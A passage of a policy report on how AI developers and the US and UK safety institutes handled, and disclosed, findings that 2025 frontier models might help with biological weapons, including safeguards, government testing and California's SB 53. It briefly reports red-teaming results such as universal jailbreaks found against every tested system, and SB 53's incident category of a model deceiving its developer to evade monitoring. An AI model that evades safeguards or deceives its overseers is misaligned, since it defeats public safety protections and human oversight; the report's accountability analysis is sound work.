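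Google DeepMind tests its models for dangerous capabilities at intervals, so a new model could cross a CCL between rounds of tests. To guard against this, the company sets the alert threshold "significantly below" the CCL, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). If a model stays below the threshold, Google DeepMind considers it unlikely that any of its models will reach the CCL before the next regular tests. It also runs extra tests when it sees or expects an exceptional jump in capability.

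When a model sets off the alert, the company can no longer assume that its models will stay below the CCL until the next round of tests, so it tests more often and prepares safeguards early. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general-purpose model that came before Deep Think, was the first to set off an alert, for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind was confident that 2.5 Pro had not reached the cyber CCL, but thought that a revised model might do so within a few months.

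Gemini 2.5 Pro did not trigger the CBRN alert. Its answers were accurate and detailed enough that they might lower some barriers for an attacker with few resources, but it did not reliably get past the main bottlenecks, and Gemini 2.0 could already have provided much of the same material. Google DeepMind concluded that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CBRN level. The assessment covered versions of 2.5 Pro up to 06-17 (apparently 17 June). About six weeks later, the company released a model that it could not rule out had reached the CBRN level.

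Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests on Deep Think after noticing "exceptional differences" from 2.5 Pro, so the provision for extra tests worked. But an alert is most useful well before there is any doubt about whether a model has reached the CCL, and here both came at once. Either the model had improved faster than the safety margin allowed for, or the tests were too imprecise to distinguish the alert threshold from the CCL. The company's later conclusion that Deep Think was below the CCL makes the second explanation more likely.

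### What Google DeepMind found

Google DeepMind based the alert mainly on the judgement of eight internal and seven external experts and on the model's general capabilities, rather than on a single test score. The experts worked through attack scenarios that seemed worth investigating given earlier test results. Their estimates of how likely an attack was to succeed without the model varied, but they estimated that the model provided substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

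Google DeepMind did not publish any of the experts' estimates or a numerical threshold for the alert, so outsiders cannot tell how far Deep Think exceeded the alert threshold or how close it came to the CCL.

The other evidence was weaker but supported the same conclusion. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test the company reported. These tests cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. On open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats, its answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate, but it still could not consistently get through every bottleneck. The company had no open-ended chemical tests of its own and relied on outside testers for that field.

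Those testers had only interim results when Google DeepMind released Deep Think, and the company planned further testing. They found some specific, usable technical help and better planning, along with occasional mistakes that only an expert would notice. The mistakes matter because the CCL concerns attackers with few resources, who are presumably less likely to catch them.

In its summary of the results, Google DeepMind wrote that it needed further study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the CCL. Later in the model card, where it explained the safeguards, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had done so. This statement is stronger than an alert alone would justify, and it is close to Anthropic's position on Opus 4. Deep Think also set off the cyber alert, but the company stated plainly that the model had not reached the cyber CCL.

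Google DeepMind was sure that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold, but not that it had reached the critical capability level (CCL). The Decoder reversed this, reporting that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas" and "may have reached" the alert threshold. The article also said the alert meant that the model could significantly help attackers with few resources develop weapons of mass destruction, which is roughly the definition of the CCL. An official who had read only the article could easily have thought that the company had confirmed the more serious finding.

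### The safeguards

Google DeepMind ran its capability tests without the new safeguards, then added several before release. Some stop the model from giving answers that would materially help with a CBRN attack, and usage limits make it harder to extract such answers through repeated attempts. An automated system reviews conversations afterwards and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists. The company can then disable the user's account.

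Reviewing conversations afterwards cannot stop the first dangerous answer. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind expected an attacker to return to the model many times, which would give the company more chances to notice. This argument is reasonable if the attacker needs help throughout a long project, but weaker if they need help with only one difficult step.

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal safety case before launch, but the company did not publish it. The company also said that its protections against theft already met the standard its framework recommends for a model at CBRN Uplift Level 1. It therefore applied much the same safeguards and security to Deep Think as it would have to a model that had reached the CCL.

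### Whether Google DeepMind had to tell a government

Under its framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with government authorities if a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This aim would apply to Deep Think only if the model met all of these conditions.

The first condition of the promise, as Google DeepMind worded it in February 2025, is "if we assess that a model has reached a CCL". In August the company had not finished its assessment, so the condition, read literally, was not met. Google DeepMind's promise had no equivalent of Anthropic's rule for cases where testing cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

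The condition could reasonably be read more broadly. If doubt about whether the model had reached the CCL was enough reason to prepare a safety case and add safeguards, it could also have been enough reason to inform a government. However, in its later account of its practice, the company says it will "mitigate accordingly" when it cannot rule out that a model is at a CCL, and does not mention telling anyone.

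The second condition is that the risk is unmitigated. Google DeepMind wrote that its safeguards "address the risks we have identified", so by its own account the risk was mitigated when the public got access. For some time before launch, the company had a model that might have reached the CCL, and it may not yet have finished the safeguards. But the public could not use the model then, so the main danger would have been theft, and the company said it already had the recommended protection against that. It did not publish the date of the alert, so the length of this period is unknown.

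The company did not say whether it considered the risk material. Its experts had found substantial uplift in parts of an attack, but the company also stressed that a real attack would require restricted materials and specialised skills and would be prone to failure. The materiality condition probably adds little to the other two, because Google DeepMind defines a CCL as a level at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without appropriate safeguards. If a model had reached that level and lacked those safeguards, it would be hard to call the risk immaterial.

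On these terms, Google DeepMind could consistently say that it had nothing to share.

A promise to inform governments only of unmitigated risk does not apply when the company trusts its own safeguards, even if that trust is misplaced. Whether the safeguards work is one of the things a government would most want to check. OpenAI, for example, considered GPT-5's safeguards sufficient despite the attack that UK AISI had found.

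Google DeepMind published the alert on the day of release, so any official could read about it, but those who learned of it that way would have had no time to act before launch. The company left out the attack scenarios and the safety case, which officials would have needed to judge its decision for themselves. The framework did not prevent Google DeepMind from sharing these privately, and the company may have done so.

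### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best evidence of how Google dealt with government testers in 2025 concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not set off the CBRN alert. Google released it in March without a model card, which led to a dispute over whether the company had broken its safety promises.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a model card |
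| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card with little about safety tests |
| 28 April | Google adds test results and mentions outside testers without naming them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 1 August | Google releases Deep Think and its model card on the same day |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians about Gemini 2.5 Pro |

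In April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that a Google DeepMind spokesperson had described pre-release internal tests and promised more documentation. The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

Google said the delay was because the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the company used such releases to collect feedback and would publish a model card when the model was ready for full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already made the model available to all its hundreds of millions of free users. An experimental label is a poor reason to delay safety information when that many people can use the model.

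The parliamentarians, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, addressed their letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. In the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), they accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in testing. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

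The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. They also asked it to name the government agencies and other outside parties that tested each release, and to give the exact dates of their work, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). If Google had disclosed these testing details for Deep Think, it would be much easier to establish what the British government knew.

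Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said its models went through safety checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March.

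The admission meant that UK AISI could not have warned Google or ministers about the model before the public had it, though it could still find problems for Google to fix in later versions. Google could argue that the March release did not count as deployment, and that UK AISI therefore had access before the model was deployed in its final version in June. The letter's request for a clear definition of deployment was aimed at this kind of argument.

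Like Google, OpenAI was late, taking 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool. xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had concentrated on Google because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

Only part of the criticism applies to Deep Think. The complaint about unnamed testers applies, but the complaint about delay does not, because Google published the model's card, including the CBRN finding, on the day of release. The letter was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is not evidence that UK AISI was denied early access to Deep Think.

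### Whether either government tested Deep Think

The Deep Think card does not name any outside testers or say when they worked. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the outside groups testing 2.5 Pro included civil society and commercial organisations. Google paid them and gave them access to a May preview for several weeks, but they did not test the final version. The description does not mention a government body, though Google later confirmed that UK AISI had received the model.

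Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly refers only to "third party evaluator(s)", without naming a government tester or dating the outside work. But in the model's launch announcement on 18 November, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote that Google had given early access to "bodies like the UK AISI".

The Deep Think card's omission of UK AISI is therefore only weak evidence that the institute was not involved. In December, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its "most capable models". Deep Think seems to qualify, since it outscored 2.5 Pro on all the reasoning, mathematics and coding tests in its card. The company's statement in August that Gemini 2.5 was "no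 exception" could also cover Deep Think, although the spokesperson was responding to criticism of 2.5 Pro.

The evidence for access before 1 August is much weaker. A few months earlier, UK AISI had received 2.5 Pro only after its release. When Google was criticised for this in late August, saying that the institute had tested Deep Think in advance would have helped its case, but neither TIME nor Fortune reported such a statement. UK AISI quite possibly tested Deep Think at some point, but it may well have received the model at the same time as the public or later.

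Even if UK AISI's testers had early access, that would not show that British officials knew about the alert. The company's conclusion depended heavily on its experts' estimates, which the testers might not have seen.

Google seems to have involved testers earlier with later models. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro, it held back the model's Deep Think mode for some weeks for more safety evaluations and input from testers. Google and UK AISI also expanded their partnership in December by signing a research memorandum that covers access to Google's models and data, joint publications, and work on monitoring how AI systems reason. In their account of the memorandum, Isaac and Larter mention no duty to tell the institute when a model sets off an alert or reaches a CCL.

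### The American institute

Google DeepMind had no publicly announced testing agreement with CAISI when it released Deep Think. Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024) named only OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories of the August 2024 agreements. NIST announced an agreement with Google DeepMind on 5 May 2026, nine months after Deep Think came out.

NIST said that the new agreements build on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated. MeriTalk reported that those partnerships were with Anthropic and OpenAI, so NIST's announcement is not evidence that Google already had one.

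The 2026 agreement allows CAISI to evaluate models before release and to test them in classified settings. NIST said developers frequently gave the institute versions with reduced safeguards or none, which would let officials examine dangerous abilities directly. If Google had signed such an agreement a year earlier, CAISI would have had a clear way to get early access to Deep Think.

There is little reason to think that CAISI knew about the Deep Think alert before 1 August. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a public agreement with the American institute and have described its testing of their models, but there is no such agreement or company account for Deep Think. CAISI may still have had contact with Google, since a company can give officials access without a public agreement. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and NIST's announcement did not list the models, so Deep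 Think could have been among them.

### How Google DeepMind settled the question

In the November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met" by Deep Think. The company did not say when it reached this conclusion or describe the analysis. The conclusion lends some support to the decision to wait, since a government notified in August would have received a warning that the company later withdrew. But that government would also have known about the possible danger while people were using the model and the company was still unsure, which is when a warning is most useful.

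Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the CBRN alert, although it was a newer model and did better than Deep Think on a test about cloning DNA. Its score on a virology troubleshooting test did not change significantly. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in September to assess how much additional harm a model was likely to cause in the real world, with less emphasis on its capabilities alone. Experts found that Gemini 3 Pro would mostly save attackers time, and the company judged that this would not cause severe additional harm.

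The new approach is sensible in principle, because a model can know a lot about biology without making an attack much more likely. The company also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work using either AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. Such a trial is closer to a real attack than a written test is. But Google DeepMind did not say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert, so an official comparing the two reports could not tell how much of the change came from the model rather than the new method.

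The company's position was the same in July 2026, when it launched a programme to help governments and researchers prevent and respond to biological threats. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* cites Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, as saying that its models had not yet reached the critical level and that Google would not launch a model reaching that level without appropriate safeguards. If she was right, no Gemini model had yet met even the first condition of the company's promise to inform governments about a biological risk.

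## What the US and British institutes disclosed themselves

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published a biological assessment that names Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, or to have said that a company notified it about any of them. UK AISI published a fair amount about the biological abilities of frontier models in general, without naming the models. CAISI published scores for Opus 4 and GPT-5, but only to compare Chinese models with them, and the scores have almost nothing to do with biological weapons. Nearly all the public detail about what the institutes learned about the four models comes from the companies.

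### Short statements in September 2025

In September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and NIST, on CAISI's behalf, issued statements that mostly refer readers to the companies' posts. NIST added that CAISI had done its evaluations in partnership with UK AISI. Neither statement names a model, mentions biology or refers to a capability threshold.

The institutes gave the companies' accounts some support by recommending the posts, but linking to a post does not mean vouching for every sentence in it. The posts also don't mention formal notice, so recommending them did not confirm that any was given.

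UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), was more explicit that December, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new universal jailbreaks. This confirms in the institute's own words that the work concerned biology. The count is higher than the dozen or so reports OpenAI had described, presumably because it includes Anthropic's. However, it covers only weaknesses in safeguards, and Beaumont did not say which models had them.

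### The named evaluations of 2024

The institutes had been more open less than a year earlier. In November 2024, US AISI (as CAISI was then called) and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, four weeks after the model's release. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed in December, 13 days after that model's release. In both reports, the institutes named the model, compared it with similar ones, and confirmed that they had given the developer their findings before release.

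The American institute gave the upgraded Sonnet multiple-choice questions about biological research tasks. The model did about as well as comparable models, and in most cases significantly worse than human experts. When it could also use bioinformatics software, its scores rose, sometimes above the experts'. The results for o1 were similar. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, both outside the Department of Commerce, helped with the biological tests of o1 before its release.

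UK AISI also studied the biological abilities of both models but withheld the results, and both publications state that it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The full technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives British methods and results for hacking and software development, but its biology section contains only American work. UK AISI was therefore already keeping its biological findings private before any company had announced a model like Opus 4. Its failure to publish such findings in 2025 was to be expected, whether or not it had received a warning.

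The change on the American side is more informative, because the US institute had published biological results for a named model and then apparently stopped. Its priorities may have changed after the new administration took office. The results may also have become more sensitive, since it is easier to publish that a model falls short of experts than that it outperforms them.

A report on Opus 4 like the institutes' 2024 reports would have shown that officials had tested its biological abilities before release, but not that Anthropic had told them about ASL-3. The institutes judged models against one another and against human experts, not against the developers' thresholds. They also warned that the o1 results did not indicate whether a system was "safe or appropriate for release".

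### UK AISI's anonymous biological results

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains much more about biology than anything else either institute released that year. It draws on tests of more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025, a period that includes all four releases. UK AISI wanted to illustrate trends rather than compare developers, so it did not identify which models produced its biological results.

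Some of the results are striking:

- On more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38%. The best model scored up to 60% higher, which works out at about 61%.
- On questions about troubleshooting biology experiments, experts averaged 44%. The best systems scored almost 90% higher, or roughly 83%, and every frontier model that UK AISI was then testing beat the experts.
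- When the troubleshooting questions included images, such as a photograph of a petri dish, models outperformed experts for the first time in mid-2025.
- Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid (a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering), but still struggled to complete the whole design.

UK AISI also studied uplift by asking people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The group with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

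Even the low end of that interval is a large effect. This is firmer evidence of uplift than OpenAI's quiz on abrin and anthrax or Anthropic's planning trial, though writing a feasible protocol is much easier than carrying out an attack. UK AISI also wrote that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gave no figures.

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. These two may include one of the four models, but UK AISI identified them only as Model A and Model B.

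The model that surpassed the experts on images in mid-2025 could have been Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out at around the same time.

UK AISI wrote at the end of its section on biology and chemistry that it continues to assess systems "relative to labs' own risk thresholds". Its staff could therefore judge to some extent for themselves whether a model had reached High capability or needed ASL-3, and would have needed a formal notice less. UK AISI did not say which models it had assessed in this way, or whether it was already doing so between May and August.

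The anonymity seems specific to biology. UK AISI's list of posts includes alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 from November 2025, and evaluations of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 from 2026, all under the models' names. The list, which runs to late October 2026, has no such post about the four models' biological abilities. Its two biology posts from that month are about specialised biological models and whether coding agents can rebuild them.

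### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's publications in this period focused on Chinese developers. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The main findings also cover cost, hacking, agent hijacking, political bias and adoption, but not biology.

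In its December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI again gave scores for GPT-5 and Opus 4. Its closest test to biology was GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-5 scored 86.9%, Kimi 83.8% and Opus 4 78.8%. Opus 4 scored lowest even though Anthropic had put it under ASL-3 because it might help people make weapons, which shows that a general science test is a poor measure of that danger.

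The pattern continued in 2026. NIST's summary of CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 lists five fields, none of them biological misuse. In July, NIST published a joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the exception. CAISI asked this Chinese model and recent American ones sensitive biological questions, and found that GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail. It measured only compliance and detail, not accuracy. The American models also came out later than the four released in 2025. Still, CAISI was evidently willing to publish something about biological safeguards, at least when the comparison favoured American companies.

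CAISI's instructions probably explain much of this imbalance. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models as appropriate. According to a summary by NIST (2026), the plan also asked the government to build and maintain national security evaluations in general. The summary includes no instruction to publish the results for American models.

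| Publication | Models | Biological content |
|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluations, November and December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, by name | American results only |
| Statements, September 2025 | None named | None |
| CAISI on DeepSeek, September 2025 | GPT-5 and Opus 4, for comparison | None in the main findings |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5 and Opus 4, for comparison | General science questions |
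| UK AISI's trends report, December 2025 | Biological results anonymous | Extensive |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Later American models, for comparison | Willingness to answer sensitive questions |

### Whether the knowledge reached other officials

The American institute, CAISI, could share its findings with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST slides from March 2026 list members from the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. One of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national security partners for use in their own work, and biology is among the fields that CAISI tests. If CAISI found something alarming in GPT-5, it was supposed to tell people in other agencies, but the slides do not show that it told them anything.

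Officials could also have learned about the models from the companies' contractors. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions a national security briefing on the capabilities of frontier models and a separate briefing for CAISI staff working on biological standards. SecureBio had tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 for OpenAI and helped develop at least three of the tests Anthropic used on Opus 4, so few outsiders knew more about these models. SecureBio did not name the models it discussed and may not have been free to share unpublished results.

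CAISI was still building up its own biological testing after the four releases. In October 2025, Signature Science (2025) announced that CAISI had selected it to develop chemical and biological benchmarks, under an arrangement worth up to $3 million. The company had also worked on tests for Anthropic and OpenAI. This overlap is understandable in a small field, but it makes the government's evidence somewhat less independent of the evidence from the companies.

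British ministers had made biological weapons an explicit priority before any of the four releases. In February, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that UK AISI's new name reflected its focus on risks such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. By the end of the year, the institute had held exercises and briefings "with national security partners and across government", according to Beaumont. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's findings as informing day-to-day dealings with companies, national security partners and other countries.

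Some of this very likely concerned biology, so some British officials outside UK AISI probably knew in general terms that models were becoming more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. These descriptions don't show whether any minister knew before 22 May that Anthropic was about to activate ASL-3.

### What legislators were told

In October 2025, Narayan, a minister in UK AISI's parent department, told Parliament that the institute tests models before and after deployment, in voluntary collaboration with developers, and had tested more than 30 (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In January 2026, Narayan was asked in a written question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Narayan,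 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

If ministers won't list the models that UK AISI has tested, they are unlikely to volunteer that a company warned them about one. Access is a less sensitive subject than a dangerous finding, and some of the companies had already publicised their work with the institute. Narayan answered another question that day about what the government could do to delay or ban a model that the institute judged a serious CBRN risk. That question was hypothetical, and was not about whether the institute had ever made such a judgement.

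In June 2026 a minister again told Parliament, without naming a model, that UK AISI "has early access and is able to test the risks", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

A US House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biosecurity on 17 December 2025. Its chairman, John Joyce, said the government had to keep assessing whether its "safeguards and reporting systems are adequate" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*). Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave expert evidence (Pannu, 2025, *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*), but an academic could explain the danger to Congress without having any way of knowing whether a company had privately contacted an agency.

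The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* also advised Congress that no single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity, and that the only enforceable penalties come from a programme covering certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

A single search of congressional hearings found no statement that a company had notified the government about any of the four models. The search did not cover reports by inspectors general and auditors or documents released under freedom of information laws. Any of these sources could still contain a record of a notice.

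### How much the silence shows

A notice might exist and never become public for ordinary reasons. Announcing that officials are worried about a particular model could tell attackers which one to use. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the results for an unreleased product private, and CAISI's agreements provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results", according to NIST's slides. The institutes also depend on voluntary access, so they have a reason not to embarrass the developers who provide it.

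CAISI keeps most of its work private. It seems to have published only a handful of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026. According to NIST, the completed evaluations included some of models that were still unreleased. Some of CAISI's agreements may also be private. The March slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs", but the government had announced only two at the time. The three may include UK AISI and another federal agency, which the list names next, or a third developer could have had an unannounced agreement.

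A company might also have had reasons never to send a notice. No law required one, and only Anthropic had firmly promised one. The institutes were already testing some of the models, so a company may have thought a separate message would add nothing. It may have reached its decision only days before the launch, when it was about to publish the finding anyway. Or it may have worried that a formal warning would lead officials to ask for a delay.

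Public silence is only weak evidence that a company did not give notice, as a calculation with assumed numbers shows. Suppose that the company gave notice in 50 of 100 cases like these, that the public hears about 30% of notices, and that there are no false reports of notice. The public then learns of 15 notices and hears nothing in the other 85 cases. The company gave notice in 35 of those 85 cases, or about 41%, so silence lowers the probability of notice from 50% to 41%.

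The result depends heavily on the 30%.

| Assumed chance that the public would hear of a notice | Chance that the company gave notice, after silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

CAISI's past practice suggests that 30% may be too high, at least if the public had to rely on the institute. The figure would rise towards 90% if a rule required agencies or companies to publish such notices, or if companies routinely reported them in system cards. A full search of released documents would also raise it, as would a direct question that an official had to answer. It would rise slightly over time, because people leave their jobs and talk to journalists.

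The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thinks Anthropic's promise made a notice 80% likely would lower that estimate only to 74%. A lower starting estimate would be reasonable for OpenAI, which had made no such promise.

The company and the institute may both be silent because of the same confidentiality terms, so their silences should not be counted as two separate pieces of evidence. If the terms explain both, the second silence adds almost nothing to the first. If the silences were independent, and the company and the institute each had a 30% chance of revealing a notice, the probability that one was given would fall to 33%.

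### What reviewers found missing from the companies' reports

Since the institutes published so little, outsiders have had to rely on the companies' system cards, which also have gaps. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist of the information readers need to judge a chemical or biological benchmark. Of the four models, they included only Opus 4. The other two reports were for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

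For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one of the reports had most or some of the required information. But for any single test, a report usually satisfied far fewer. Anthropic's best-documented test of Opus 4 fully or partly met 11 of 23 criteria, OpenAI's best for o3 met 11 of 20 and Google DeepMind's best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. (The totals differ because some criteria do not apply to every test.)

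None of the reports included an example question. This is a particular problem for private tests, such as Anthropic's 33 questions about biological weapons, because a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall a fact or plan a difficult procedure. None fully described how the testers got the best performance out of the model, which matters because a model can score much lower with poor prompting or too few tools.

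The companies also did not say what combination of results would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests, but its decision on Opus 4 shows that a reader could not work out the classification just by adding up the results.

Google DeepMind left human scores out of its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the missing scores and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, which makes that comparison less reliable.

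The review covers only benchmarks, so it leaves out Anthropic's planning trial and all the red-teaming. The three reviewers accept that others could reasonably score the reports differently. Their checklist has no item on whether a developer told a government about its findings.

To get around the problem of secrecy, the reviewers suggested that a developer could give the sensitive details to an independent body, which would check them and publicly confirm that the testing was sound. CAISI and UK AISI were well placed to do this for Opus 4 or GPT-5, and could have done it without describing any attack scenarios.

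## Whether the same findings would have to be reported under the rules made since

A company that made the same findings today as in summer 2025 would not have to notify any American government. California now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model, and New York will require published reports from 1 January 2027. But California does not treat a worrying test result as a reportable incident, and New York probably won't either. The federal government would probably first hear of a biological finding through its arrangement for seeing top models before release, which is officially voluntary and has secret terms. Anthropic has dropped its promise to notify the US government.

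To compare the rules, suppose a company with billions of dollars in revenue finishes testing a new model and cannot rule out that it has crossed the company's biological threshold. The company adds filters and tighter security, then releases the model three weeks later. Nobody has been hurt, nobody has stolen the model, and users can reach it only through the company's servers. This is close to what happened with Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and not far from OpenAI's two precautionary classifications.

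### California: a public summary, but no incident report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's revoked order. That total includes the computation used for later fine-tuning and for any earlier model the developer built on, so a modified version of an existing model can exceed the threshold even if the modification took little computation. The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Google DeepMind would meet this test because of Google's revenue.

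Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
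- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The company's finding fits none of them, because the first three require actual harm and the fourth requires deception by the model. Even if a thief copied the model's weights, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. A faster deadline of 24 hours applies when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only for something that already counts as a critical safety incident.

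The law should arguably be read more broadly. The legislature wrote in its opening findings that incident reporting helps the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, and it told courts to interpret the law liberally. A model's potential to help a novice make a biological weapon is a good example of such a capability.

This argument would probably fail, because the definition is a closed list that legislators deliberately shortened. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written two and a half weeks before the governor signed the bill, amendments had limited some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm" and folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The law has since proved too narrow to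 cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

The finding would instead appear in a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk includes a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer must summarise the assessment even if it did not confirm such a risk.

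A system card is enough to meet this requirement, and the cards published with the four models in 2025 would probably have met most of it. SB 53 therefore mainly made an existing practice compulsory. Officials don't get any earlier warning under it, since a company can publish on launch day and does not have to send the state a copy. The company can also remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

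The law would have made more difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 without a model card. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, and the law has no exemption for models labelled "experimental". It does exempt access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but Google could hardly have relied on that exemption for a model it had offered to hundreds of millions of people.

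SB 53 would have been less useful for finding out which governments had tested a model. A developer has to describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it does not have to name them or give dates. Google DeepMind's reference to "specialist independent groups" might well meet that requirement.

### The confidential summaries

California does receive some information privately. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of their models. They can submit these summaries through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

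The company in the example might have nothing to put in such a summary. It is worried that the public could misuse the model, which is a risk from release rather than internal use. If it had also assessed whether an employee could misuse the unprotected version, that assessment would count, and Cal OES would learn at least indirectly that the model had dangerous biological abilities.

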